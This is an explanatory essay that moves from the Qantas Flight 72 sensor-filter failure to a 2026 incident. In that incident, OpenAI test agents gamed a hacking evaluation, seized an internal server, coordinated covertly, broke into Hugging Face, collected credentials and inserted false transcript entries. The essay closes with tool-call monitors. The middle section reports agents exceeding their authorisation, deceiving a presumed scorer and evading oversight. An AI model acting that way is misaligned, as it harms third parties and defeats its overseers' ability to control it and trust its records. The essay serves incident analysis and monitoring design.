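Three primary and two secondary flight control computers use these data. One primary computer, normally number 1, acts as the master and calculates how the control surfaces should move. Each computer has two channels with separate processors and power supplies. The command channel calculates and issues the order, while the monitor channel repeats the calculation and compares the results. If the two results differ by more than a set amount for a set time, another computer takes over. Different teams wrote the software for the two channels, which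 makes it unlikely that both contain the same coding error, but the teams worked from the same specification.

The A330 has several ways to take a faulty unit's air data out of use. The unit's self-test can mark the data invalid, so other systems ignore them. The primary computers can compare the three units and reject one that disagrees with the others. A pilot can also switch off either part of a unit with a button on the overhead panel. On Flight 72, none of these removed unit 1's air data before the pitch-downs.

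### Outvoting a wrong reading

Suppose the three units report angles of 2.0, 2.1 and 50.6 degrees. The median, or middle value, is 2.1 degrees. The mean is

$$\frac{2.0 + 2.1 + 50.6}{3} \approx 18.2$$

which is far from what any sensor measured. The median would still be 2.1 if the wrong reading were 90 degrees, because two sound units outvote a faulty one however large its error. The mean gives every reading a share of the result, so a single large error can spoil it.

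The A330's computers used the median for most measurements, but not for the angle of attack. Sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage, and sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. When the aircraft slips sideways through the air, both sensors on the right can be wrong in the same way and outvote the correct one on the left. Airbus therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, one from each side, and added a filter to keep a faulty reading out of that average. According to the ATSB, it worked as follows:

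1. Twenty-five times a second, the computer compared each of the three angles with their median.
2. If angle 1 or angle 2 was too far from the median, the computer stopped using the current readings and held the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
3. If the deviation lasted more than one second, the computer rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight and used the other two units.
4. When the 1.2 seconds ended, the computer took one fresh average of the angles from the units still in use. It did not compare this value with the median or limit how far it could jump.
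5. The computer then returned to normal operation, in which the average could change only gradually.

This filter handled the obvious faults. A single half-second spike would end before the computer took its fresh value. If a reading stayed wrong for one second, the computer would reject it while still using the held value.

Two short spikes could get past the computer's checks. Suppose one lasts from 0 to 0.5 seconds and another from 1.0 to 1.6 seconds. Neither lasts long enough for the computer to reject the unit. At 1.2 seconds, during the second spike, the computer takes a new value and accepts it without a check. If the false angle is 50.6 degrees and the true one is 2.3, the average is about 26 degrees. The computer also limits how fast the value can change, which normally protects against sudden errors but here prolongs the error by making the value fall slowly after the spike ends.

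Averaging also made the false reading look more plausible. An angle above 30 degrees would have switched the computers to a simpler mode without the main protection against high angles. The raw reading was well over that limit, but the average was only 26 degrees. In response, the computers applied two corrections at once: 4 degrees of elevator from the protection against stalling and 6 degrees from a function that counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed.

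Airbus tested this explanation in a simulator. A second spike that continued for about 0.4 seconds after the holding period reproduced the elevator movement captured by the flight recorder. The second pitch-down required at least four spikes and two holding periods. The recorder stored only one of the sixteen angle readings that each unit sent every second, so the exact pattern of spikes is a reconstruction.

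### The two minutes before the first pitch-down

The table gives the main events in Western Australian time.

| Time | Event | Time since the fault began |
|---|---|---|
| 12:40:26 | Unit 1 begins to send false data | – |
| 12:40:28 | Autopilot disconnects | 2 seconds |
| 12:40:31 | Recorder shows a failure of unit 1's inertial part | 5 seconds |
| 12:40:34 | First recorded false angle, 50.6° | 8 seconds |
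| 12:42:27 | First pitch-down | 2 min 1 s |
| 12:43:45 | Crew switch the source of the captain's attitude display | 3 min 19 s |
| 12:45:08 | Second pitch-down | 4 min 42 s |
| 13:32 | Landing at Learmonth | about 52 min |

In the first pitch-down, the nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain pulled back on his sidestick almost at once, but the computers' corrections overrode his input for about 1.8 seconds. The aircraft descended 690 feet over 23 seconds before it began returning to its previous altitude. In the second pitch-down, the nose reached 3.5 degrees below the horizon, and the captain's inputs had no effect for about 2.8 seconds.

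Once the aircraft pitched down, no one could have detected it and stopped it before people were injured. The elevators reached their furthest position within about a second, and the strongest downward acceleration followed a second later. The useful time to intervene was the two minutes before, when unit 1 was already sending false data but the aircraft was still level.

The autopilot's computer detected a problem very early in that window. Its command channel used the median value from all three units, while its monitor channel used unit 1 alone. When unit 1 went wrong, the two channels calculated different orders. The computer disconnected the autopilot two seconds after the false data began, once the difference had lasted a tenth of a second.

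The aircraft's systems detected the problem quickly, but they disconnected the autopilot rather than unit 1, and the primary flight control computers continued to use the unit's angle readings. Several other systems also recorded problems with unit 1 within the first minute. Their reports went to the aircraft's maintenance computer, which did not show the crew a message naming the unit as the common cause.

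### Sound computers removed

The paired channels in the flight control computers did not detect that the angle was false, because both received data from the same three units and ran the same filter. Each reached a value of about 26 degrees and calculated that the nose should go down.

The two channels disagreed only because their clocks were not synchronised. One channel took its fresh value slightly before the other, and their values then fell back at slightly different times. The difference was enough for the monitor channel of computer 1 to report an elevator control fault. The recorders did not store the exact time of this report, but the ATSB puts it about two seconds after the pitch-down began and roughly a second after the elevators reached their furthest position.

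Computer 1 then handed control of the elevators to computer 2, and computer 3 became the master. About a second later, the channels in computer 3 disagreed for the same reason, and it shut down. The second pitch-down produced faults in computers 2 and 3, leaving computer 1 as master but unable to run the normal control mode. The system reverted to a mode with fewer protections, a secondary computer took over the elevators, and the pilots had to trim the aircraft by hand.

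Engineers later found nothing wrong with computers 1 and 2, and the only defect in computer 3 affected an input it did not use in that position. The comparison had therefore taken functions away from computers that were working as designed, while the air data from unit 1 remained in use. The removals did limit the second pitch-down to about 6 degrees of elevator instead of 10, because the simpler mode lacked stall protection.

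### What the crew could switch off

Pressing the button for unit 1's air data would have stopped the false angles from reaching the flight control computers, but the crew had little reason to press it. The pilots' displays do not show the angle of attack, and the first messages reported a fault in the unit's inertial part, not its air data. The accompanying instruction was to take the captain's attitude and heading from unit 3. The crew did this after the first pitch-down, but it changed only where the captain's displays got those data.

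A fault light beside the air data button would have been a clearer signal, but only unit 1 could turn it on, and unit 1's self-test had not identified the fault. A message about the air data appeared at 13:13, more than half an hour after the first pitch-down. It came from unit 3, which had detected bad data from unit 1, and the required actions included switching off unit 1's air data. By then, messages were scrolling so often that the crew could not work through them, and the ATSB could not determine how long this one stayed on the screen. The crew left the air data on until landing.

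Most of the other alerts were false. Between the autopilot's disconnection and the first pitch-down, the cockpit voice recorder picked up at least 22 caution chimes, ten stall warnings and seven overspeed warnings. The crew could not silence them permanently. The captain recognised that his airspeed and altitude displays were unreliable and flew by the standby instruments and the first officer's display, so his own decisions no longer depended on unit 1. He had no indication that the flight control computers were still using its data.

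Qantas's maintenance staff in Sydney could read the aircraft's fault reports by data link. At 13:10 they told the crew that unit 1 seemed to be common to the messages. They later suggested switching off primary computer 3. The crew did so at 13:20, but the warnings continued because that computer was not causing them.

Switching on the seat-belt sign before the first pitch-down could also have reduced the harm, and the crew didn't need a diagnosis to do it. At least 60 passengers were seated with their belts unfastened, and they and those standing were injured at a much higher rate than people who were strapped in. The second officer switched on the sign immediately after the first pitch-down. The crew had no particular reason to do so earlier, since the air was calm and they had received no message about the flight controls, and the ATSB judged their response timely and appropriate. Later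 crews who receive a similar set of warnings can easily switch on the sign while they look for the cause.

### When voting fails

Voting works only if most of the readings are right. If two units have the same fault and report 50.6 degrees while the third reports 2.1, the median is 50.6 and the working unit looks like the faulty one. Airbus had calculated that two units would fail together less than once in a billion flight hours. Three copies of the same model protect well against random breakdowns but less well against a design flaw, because every copy has it.

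A vote may identify a wrong reading immediately, but a system that requires the error to last for a second will never reject a unit whose errors are shorter. Unit 1 could send dozens of false angles without being rejected because it returned to normal after each one, which restarted the timer. The flight recorder stored 42 of them by the time the aircraft landed, and it sampled too slowly to catch them all.

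The two channels in the flight control computers used the same bad data, so comparing them could not expose the error. Such a comparison can catch a broken processor or a coding error in one channel, but catching bad data requires at least one channel to use a different source, as in the autopilot's computer.

### The cost of removing a sound unit

Airbus introduced the holding period that allowed the pitch-downs because it wanted to avoid isolating the wrong unit. It had first planned to use the filter from its earlier A320, which had no such period. In December 1991, during a test flight of an A340, which shares its flight control design with the A330, sensors 2 and 3 were temporarily wrong in the same way, so the computers rejected the correct air data from unit 1. Airbus redesigned the filter with a holding period of 1.2 seconds because that was the longest the aircraft could safely rely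 on an old angle while manoeuvring. After that, the computers had to use a fresh value, even if the readings still disagreed.

Rejecting a sound unit is costly because the computers lose its vote for the rest of the flight. With three units, one can fail and the other two will outvote it. With two, a disagreement shows that one is wrong but not which one. Let $p$ be the probability that any one unit fails during a flight, and suppose that failures are independent. For small $p$, the probability that the units can no longer settle a disagreement is approximately

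$$3p^2 \ \text{with three units}, \qquad 2p \ \text{with two}$$

If $p$ is 1 in 10,000, these come to 3 in 100 million and 2 in 10,000. Removing one sound unit makes the loss of a reliable vote almost 7,000 times more likely. That loss need not cause an accident, since the aircraft can revert to a simpler control mode, but it leaves the aircraft with less protection for the rest of the flight. After the accident, Airbus reviewed its filters for other measurements and found no significant weaknesses. The minor ones it found all concerned flights on which one unit was already out of use.

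Designers therefore wait before they declare a fault, accepting slower detection in exchange for fewer false alarms. On the A330, a one-second wait kept the computer from rejecting a unit because of a brief disturbance. The computer's weakness was that it did not count earlier disturbances. Airbus knew that angle-of-attack spikes occurred on many flights, but it had seen only a few on any one flight. Unit 1 caused at least ten stall warnings within two minutes. A rule that rejected a unit after, say, five spikes in two minutes would have tolerated the usual disturbances and would probably have isolated unit 1 before the first pitch-down.

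### Why testing missed the fault

The safety assessment for the flight control system ran to more than 2,000 pages. It classed a pitch-down that the crew could not counteract as "hazardous", the level below "catastrophic", but the only cause it identified was wrong data from two units at once. Airbus had considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that the filter could handle them.

That conclusion relied partly on a list of ways the sensor unit could fail, supplied by its manufacturer, Northrop Grumman. The list did not include repeated spikes that the unit sent as valid data. Airbus also told the ATSB that it was not practical to simulate every combination of inputs. A test would have exposed this weakness only if it included two spikes with the right spacing, each shorter than a second. The ATSB also looked at a sample of design manuals and checklists and found none that specifically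 mentioned repeated spikes.

The unit's own tests missed the fault because they were not designed to detect it. The processor had probably attached the label of one measurement to the value of another, such as an angle label to an altitude. The digit that represents 32,768 feet in an altitude message represents 45 degrees in an angle message, so the cruising altitude of 37,000 feet would become about 50.8 degrees. The flight recorder, which stored angles in coarser steps, would record this as 50.6 degrees, the value of the most common spike. The message was still in the correct format. The unit added a check digit to detect transmission errors, but only after the processor had assembled the message, so the check would not have revealed a wrong label.

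The fault had occurred before. On 12 September 2006, the same unit on the same aircraft produced a similarly large number of warnings, and the crew switched off the unit's air data after half an hour. The aircraft did not pitch down. Maintenance staff tested the unit afterwards, found nothing wrong and returned the aircraft to service. They followed the manufacturer's procedures, but a ground test can easily miss a fault that disappears when the unit is restarted. A record of each unit's unexplained faults would help to identify units that fail repeatedly, but Qantas's unit histories left out faults that had not led to a unit's removal.

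Investigators knew of only three occurrences of the fault in 128 million hours of operation, involving two of the more than 8,000 units built. They never established what triggered it. They considered software errors, vibration, temperature and electromagnetic interference unlikely, and had too little evidence to decide whether the trigger was a high-energy particle from the atmosphere striking a chip.

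Only one of the three occurrences caused a pitch-down, in 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. That is

$$\frac{1}{28\ \text{million}} \approx 3.6 \times 10^{-8}\ \text{per flight hour}$$

The certification rules allowed hazardous failures at a rate of up to $10^{-7}$ per hour, so the design met the legal standard. Airbus had aimed for less than $10^{-9}$, and the observed rate is about 36 times that target. A single event gives only a rough estimate of the rate, but it shows that the calculation had left out a cause of failure.

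### What changed afterwards

Airbus first gave crews a procedure for switching off a unit with these symptoms. On 27 December 2008, another Qantas A330 had the same fault in a different unit, and its crew switched off the air data 28 seconds after the fault began. The aircraft did not pitch down, but the procedure failed to shut down the unit's inertial part, so Airbus revised it. On Flight 72, a crew responding as quickly would have switched off the air data more than a minute and a half before the first pitch-down. The aircraft would still have been at some risk before the switch-off, because the first false angle appeared only eight seconds after the fault began and a harmful pair of spikes could have followed at any time.

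The lasting repair, which took longer, was to change the filter so that protection would no longer depend on a crew acting quickly. In November 2009, more than a year after the accident, CAPA's *ATSB releases second report into Qantas A330-303 in-flight upset* (2009) reported that Airbus was still modifying the flight control software. By the time of the final report, Airbus had redesigned the filter to prevent the same kind of accident. Northrop Grumman also undertook to improve the unit's self-test. The ATSB describes this change as complete in one part of its report and as planned in another. The improved test makes it more likely that a unit with this fault will mark its data as invalid, but it does not remove the fault, whose trigger remains unknown.

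## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026: AI agents whose operator noticed a week later

Unlike the faulty sensor unit on Flight 72, AI agents can look for ways around the checks on them. In July 2026, about 700 agents run by OpenAI took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. The break-in lasted from 11 July to 13 July, when Hugging Face shut the agents out. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without naming OpenAI, which did not realise until 20 July that its agents were the likely cause.

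Two long accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the company's systems, the alerts they raised and what its staff did. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) study the agents' messages and reasoning. They did the work for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, with help from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment beyond free use of its models for the analysis. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards, its response and everything after 13 July from the investigation, so the evidence about what OpenAI's staff knew comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

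### The task and what the agents did instead

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tests in which an agent has to attack a target program through one specified vulnerability. The agent passes a test by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. The agents were instructed to use only the specified vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents that made no progress began to look for ways to cheat. Many turned to an internal server that supplied software packages, where they found traces of other agents and started leaving notes for them.

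Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board on the package server. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to customers.

Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the flags without attacking the target programs. They did not simply submit them, because they assumed in their reasoning that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained the wrong way. They spent days on schemes to deceive this check, which OpenAI was not running, and their search for information about it led them to Hugging Face. There they ran commands on 41 production workers (programs that process users' datasets), collected credentials and downloaded four private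 code repositories.

This was a divergence in the strict sense, since the agents acted outside a clear instruction. They often acknowledged this in their reasoning text. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

### Who knew what, and when

The table combines the two reports. Times are in UTC.

| Date | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note for other agents | No reported observer |
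| About 26 May | Agents exchange notes and reach the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team |
| 27 June | Alert about agents scanning the research network | OpenAI's on-call responders |
| 5 July | Alert after the package server fails; agents have had control of it since 26 June | OpenAI's incident responders |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet from the rebuilt server | No reported observer |
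| 11 July, 04:38 | First confidential data leave Hugging Face | No reported observer |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | The public |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Alert about a later attack on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI's responders |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | The public |

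After the agents reached the internet on 8 July, OpenAI had about 76 hours to prevent the break-in. The next alert it reports came more than eleven days after they reached the internet, so the detection delay was over three times as long as the time available to intervene.

The window was much longer if counted from the earlier warnings. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, responders traced the network scan to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that agents were using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. OpenAI does not give their reasons. Agents in a hacking test are expected to behave like hackers, so a network scan may have looked less alarming than it would have elsewhere.

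By then the agents controlled the package server. Responders discovered this only on 5 July, after heavy traffic from the agents made the server fail. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weakness the agents had used. OpenAI brought a rebuilt server online on 6 July and resumed its cyber evaluations the next day. In Wijk and colleagues' data, the first agents started at about 21:00 on 7 July, only three hours before agents reached the internet again.

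The repair addressed the server but not the agents' behaviour. On 5 July, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Responders had seen it eight days earlier, and another team had seen one in May. Each warning was judged separately, much as the A330's computer had treated each short fault on its own.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI puts it more mildly, conceding that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

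### The signals during the break-in

#### Network traffic

OpenAI had controls on outbound traffic and a security tool that monitored the research network. The controls blocked some of the agents' requests, including a 9 July attempt to reach the internet, but OpenAI's report mentions no resulting alert. A blocked request is useful evidence that an agent is departing from its instructions, because an agent without permission to use the internet has little reason to keep trying. OpenAI now plans several independent controls that raise an alert on attempts to get around the restrictions, whether or not they succeed.

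#### Messages between agents

Neither report mentions anyone reading the new message board before the break-in was over. The board would have been easy to notice. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The part of the server that held the board eventually contained about 20 million entries. Wijk and colleagues identified around 1.2 million of these as communication between agents, and their first inspection suggested that fewer than 5% of the rest came from ordinary use. Routinely comparing the server's contents with the packages it was meant to supply would probably have exposed the board without anyone having to interpret the messages.

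#### Reasoning text

The model behind an AI agent writes out its reasoning, called its *chain of thought*, before it acts. OpenAI already had software that monitored this text, but had mainly applied it to its staff's coding agents, not to research tests like this one. The text was unusually revealing. When Wijk and colleagues searched it afterwards, they found many agents stating that the attack was out of scope, and hardly any discussing how to hide from people.

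The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). This was too much for people to read, so they spent roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits on having GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them. The model made errors that took the investigators some time to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it did not make clear that an agent's description of a code change was deceptive. A monitor built on a similar model could have the same weakness, although flagging a suspicious passage is easier than reconstructing an incident.

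The agents might also have reported what they saw, but in all the transcripts the investigators found only three to six whose reasoning even raised the possibility of alerting a person, and none did so. In that reasoning, agents dismissed reporting as outside the task or noted that there was no obvious person to tell. A reporting channel would give agents someone to tell, but it would be unwise to depend on them to use it when most of them had joined in.

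#### The victim's logs

Hugging Face was monitoring its own systems and detected the break-in first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model separates real signals from noise in the company's security data, and a combination of those signals revealed the intrusion. The announcement of Thursday 16 July, quoted in OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dates the detection to "earlier this week". Hugging Face cut off access on the Monday, so it probably took about two days to detect the intruders.

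Hugging Face responded faster than OpenAI, but two days was still too slow to prevent the main harm. The agents had needed less than 13 hours to go from running commands on one worker to having administrative access across several groups of machines. The attack had also partly faded before Hugging Face acted, when a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment at about 01:30 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended them but could not identify it.

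### How OpenAI made the connection

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Nothing in OpenAI's report suggests that anyone at OpenAI yet suspected its own agents.

The alert of 19 July concerned a separate attack, by agents in further tests, on OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual requests involving accounts and permissions. Although the alert had worked, responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping the ExploitGym runs. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and created an administrator account.

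While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. It asked Hugging Face to replace them and learned that the company had already replaced two after the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment OpenAI discovered it was responsible. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account.

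The discovery came from matching two independent records, one held by the operator and one by the victim. It depended on luck, because the alert that started it came from a separate attack. Hugging Face might have identified OpenAI from the server name anyway, but OpenAI does not say in its report when Hugging Face found that name. If Hugging Face already had the name on 17 July, a direct question about OpenAI's agents could have saved up to three days. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still attributed the intrusion to an AI agent framework.

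### What would have caught it sooner

OpenAI says its current monitoring of reasoning text would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

The claim is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its searches for this behaviour after it knew what to look for, and it does not report how often the monitor raises false alarms. If 20,000 agents were running and one in 1,000 triggered a false alarm, responders would have 20 alerts to resolve in addition to any real one. No outsider has confirmed the claim, since Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

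An earlier alert would also have needed a different decision from the one on 27 June, when a person investigated a real departure and let it continue. OpenAI has changed the rule for that decision as well as the monitoring:

- It has extended the monitoring of reasoning text to the training and testing of its most capable models. The aim is to cover every use in which a model has access to tools.
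- The system should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment.
- If the teams cannot establish conclusively within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
- New sensors watch the machines that run the agents, and OpenAI is adding traps that no legitimate program would touch.
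- A new procedure will define which behaviours staff must report to senior colleagues, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and who may order a halt.

The 30-minute rule is probably the most important of these, because it requires an evaluation to pause unless someone can show that the alert is false. It would have required a pause on 27 June, when the alert was correct but the evaluation continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Thirty minutes to notify and thirty to decide would easily fit into the day or more of warning that OpenAI claims. Parts of the plan were still unfinished in August, including a mechanism to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

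OpenAI also reports early experiments with a second model, already available to its customers, that reviews an agent's actions before they take effect. That model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. The company had switched off some of its other safeguards to measure the full extent of the models' hacking skills. A test of this kind needs stronger monitoring from outside the model to make up for the missing safeguards.

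### Where the investigators and the company differ

The reports disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions to the tasks. Hugging Face had reached the same view, according to a summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), and Fortune (2026) reported it in July. Wijk and colleagues conclude that most agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They used a language model to classify 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and it classed about 60% as primarily interested in the scorer and about 30% as primarily interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. These proportions are rough because the investigators had no time to check the model's classifications in detail. The agents' motive matters when designing a monitor, because an alarm on access to answer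 files would miss an agent looking for the scorer's code.

The reports also appear to conflict over whether the agents altered the records of their own actions. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues report that agents found a way to make a transcript show one command while the system ran another, and that at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts OpenAI supplied contain such false entries. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use a different record from those transcripts, but neither report explains this.

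All the false entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the steps that prepared them remained visible. A monitor that relied on such transcripts would still fail Schneider's condition that its input match what the system does. The investigators saw no effort to falsify the reasoning text, perhaps because the agents assumed the scorer would not read it. Agents that expected a monitor to read it might behave differently.

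Neither report establishes how far training caused the behaviour. OpenAI found that some of its training had rewarded agents for probing their surroundings, and that such probing became more common during one training run. Checking these findings was outside the investigators' remit. METR has called for independent investigations, which could take weeks or months, to trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and test whether the developer's fixes address them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

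### Detection delays in other incidents

Several other cases allow a rough comparison. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) covers misconfigured tests that went back to April. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes how an agent contacted an outside chatbot during training on 20 September and OpenAI then stopped the run. Blank cells in the table mean that information is missing.

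| Case | Start | Discovery | Discoverer | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit coding agent deletes a customer's database | July 2025 | July 2025 | The customer | July 2025 |
| Internal Meta agent exposes data | | Within about two hours | | |
| Anthropic models in misconfigured tests | April 2026 | | | 30 July 2026 |
| OpenAI agent on the Australian Medicare portal | June 2026 | | | |
| Agents take over OpenAI's package server | 26 June 2026 | 5 July 2026 | OpenAI, after an outage | August 2026 |
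| Hugging Face break-in, detected by the victim | 11 July 2026 | By 13 July 2026 | Hugging Face | 16 July 2026 |
| Hugging Face break-in, traced by the operator | 11 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | OpenAI, after a separate alert | 21 July 2026 |
| OpenAI agent contacts an outside chatbot | 20 September 2026 | | | By 25 September 2026 |

The people whose systems were damaged were the first to notice the deleted database and the Hugging Face break-in. But operators do not always notice harm to their own systems quickly. OpenAI took nine days to recognise that agents controlled its package server. The table has too few complete rows to support a general rule about who notices first.

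It also cannot show how long such departures usually last, because it includes only those that someone detected and made public. A similar case involving Google's models in a misconfigured test is missing because its dates are unavailable. The notes that OpenAI's agents exchanged in May became public only after the July break-in led to an investigation, and might otherwise have remained unknown outside the company. Operators may also disclose an incident sooner when a victim already knows about it.

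Recent cases are a particular problem for comparisons over time. A departure that began in September 2026 could appear in the table by early October only if someone had found it within a few weeks. Departures that take longer to find are still missing, so detection will seem to have become faster even if it has not.

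## Monitors that compare an AI agent's actions with its task

In the Hugging Face break-in, both companies learned what the agents were doing only after the harm had begun. An operator can place a check earlier, between an agent's decision to act and the action itself. A language model can edit a file or send an email only by writing a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and its inputs, such as a delete command and a folder. An ordinary program then carries out the request. A monitor in that program can hold each call while comparing it with the task.

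### From a proposed call to a decision

Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, describe the basic cycle, which comes from older security software:

1. The agent proposes a tool call, and the monitor holds it.
2. The monitor works out what the call would change, for example that a confidential file would end up in a public folder.
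3. The monitor tests that result against its policy.
4. If the result is acceptable, the monitor releases the call and updates its record. Otherwise it refuses the call and tells the agent why, so that the agent can try something else.

Besides allowing or refusing an agent's tool call, many systems can pass it to a person. A refused call leaves nothing to undo, just as when a trading firm's limits block an order before it is sent. But a trading limit compares one number with another, whereas an agent's authorised instruction may be a sentence such as "tidy up the project", which the designer has to turn into something a program can test. Designers have tried written rules, limits on running totals, and the judgement of a second language model.

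### Rules that cover the whole run

Software companies now package abilities for agents as *skills*, bundles of instructions, scripts and tools. Many skills contain rules in plain language, and often nothing enforces them. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that turns such rules into conditions and checks them against everything the agent has done so far.

VIGIL records each tool call as an event with four parts: the action, its named inputs, whether it succeeded, and a short extract of its output. A rule then states how events must relate to one another. One type of rule forbids an event altogether, another allows an event only after some other event, and another requires a later event in response. "Validate the file before handing it over" is of the second type. In slightly simplified notation, it becomes

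$$\bigwedge_{e}\Big(\text{handover}(e) \Rightarrow \bigvee_{e' \prec e}\big(\text{validate}(e') \wedge \text{file}(e') = \text{file}(e)\big)\Big)$$

Every event that hands over a file must come after an event that validated the same file. Because the run so far contains a finite number of events, a standard logic solver can determine whether the record violates this rule. If it does, the solver also identifies the event at fault, and the monitor blocks that event.

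Li and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that looks for moving objects in dashcam video. The agent has to estimate the camera's own movement, $M$, and allow for it. One rule requires the agent to validate its final output, a mask that marks the moving objects, and another requires it to validate intermediate results such as $M$ before using them.

| Step | Action | Rule on the mask | Rule on $M$ |
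|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Estimate $M$ | – | – |
| 2 | Align the video frames using $M$ | – | Broken: no earlier validation of $M$ |
| 3 | Produce the mask | – | – |
| 4 | Validate the mask | – | – |
| 5 | Hand over the mask | Kept: step 4 came first | – |

VIGIL would block step 2. A check of the finished mask would find nothing wrong because its format is correct, but an error in $M$ could make a pedestrian look like part of the background.

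The formula above accepts any earlier validation, so an agent could validate a file, edit it, and hand over the edited version under the same name. VIGIL's language can express a rule that would prevent this by forbidding a hand-over after each edit until the file is validated again. The designer would also need to require that the validation succeeded. Rules about later events are harder to enforce. If an agent must notify the owner after every deletion, VIGIL can check compliance only when the run ends, which fits Schneider's finding that a monitor cannot enforce such a rule by stopping the run.

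Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, 72 of which broke a rule. They compared it with AgentSpec and Progent, two earlier monitors that evaluate one call at a time, and with a language model that read the whole run.

| Monitor | Violating runs caught, of 72 | Compliant runs flagged, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| Language model | 48 | 5 |

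VIGIL's lead came from detecting violations that span several steps. On two other sets of tests, where a single action usually reveals the violation, the best competing monitor scored within 0.3 percentage points of it on a combined measure of misses and false alarms. The researchers chose runs whose instructions contained an enforceable rule, so the results provide little evidence about tasks without one.

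The remaining errors have two main causes. The language model that translates the written rules into VIGIL's notation can lose part of their meaning. In one case it dropped the word "bulk" from a rule about bulk calendar changes, so VIGIL flagged an agent for moving a single appointment. VIGIL also missed violations that took place inside scripts. One agent ran a script that created an unencrypted archive and deleted the original file without the required check in between, but VIGIL recorded only the call to the script.

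In a further 216 runs with published skills, VIGIL raised 44 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 34 as violations. One skill from the software company Databricks required agents to stop if a command-line tool was out of date, but the agent continued even though its check had not confirmed a suitable version. In another case, the agent did not depart from its written instructions. Those instructions, in skills from the chip maker NVIDIA, lacked a necessary limit on how often an agent could resubmit a failed job to expensive processors. NVIDIA acknowledged the cost problem. The researchers had replaced the external tools with stand-ins that only logged each command, so these runs show which calls VIGIL would have blocked, but not how live work would have continued after a block.

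### Limits on running totals

Any one of the repeated NVIDIA job submissions could have been reasonable, which illustrates a wider problem with judging each action separately. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps restarting a service because an attacker has planted an instruction in a log. The agent has permission to restart the service, but doing so constantly makes it unavailable. The paper's monitor therefore counts quantities across the whole task. Most of the researchers work at Perplexity, a company that sells AI search and agents.

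Before the task begins, RATION uses a language model to extract limits from the user's request, such as a named recipient, at most $200 per transfer, or at most three emails. It also matches the request to a category of earlier tasks. RATION then uses normal runs in that category to list suitable tools and set thresholds for three totals: all tool calls, calls that change data or contact a third party, and the amount of text the model processes. By default, each threshold is the 95th percentile of those runs. An ordinary program does the counting, so the agent cannot persuade it to make an exception.

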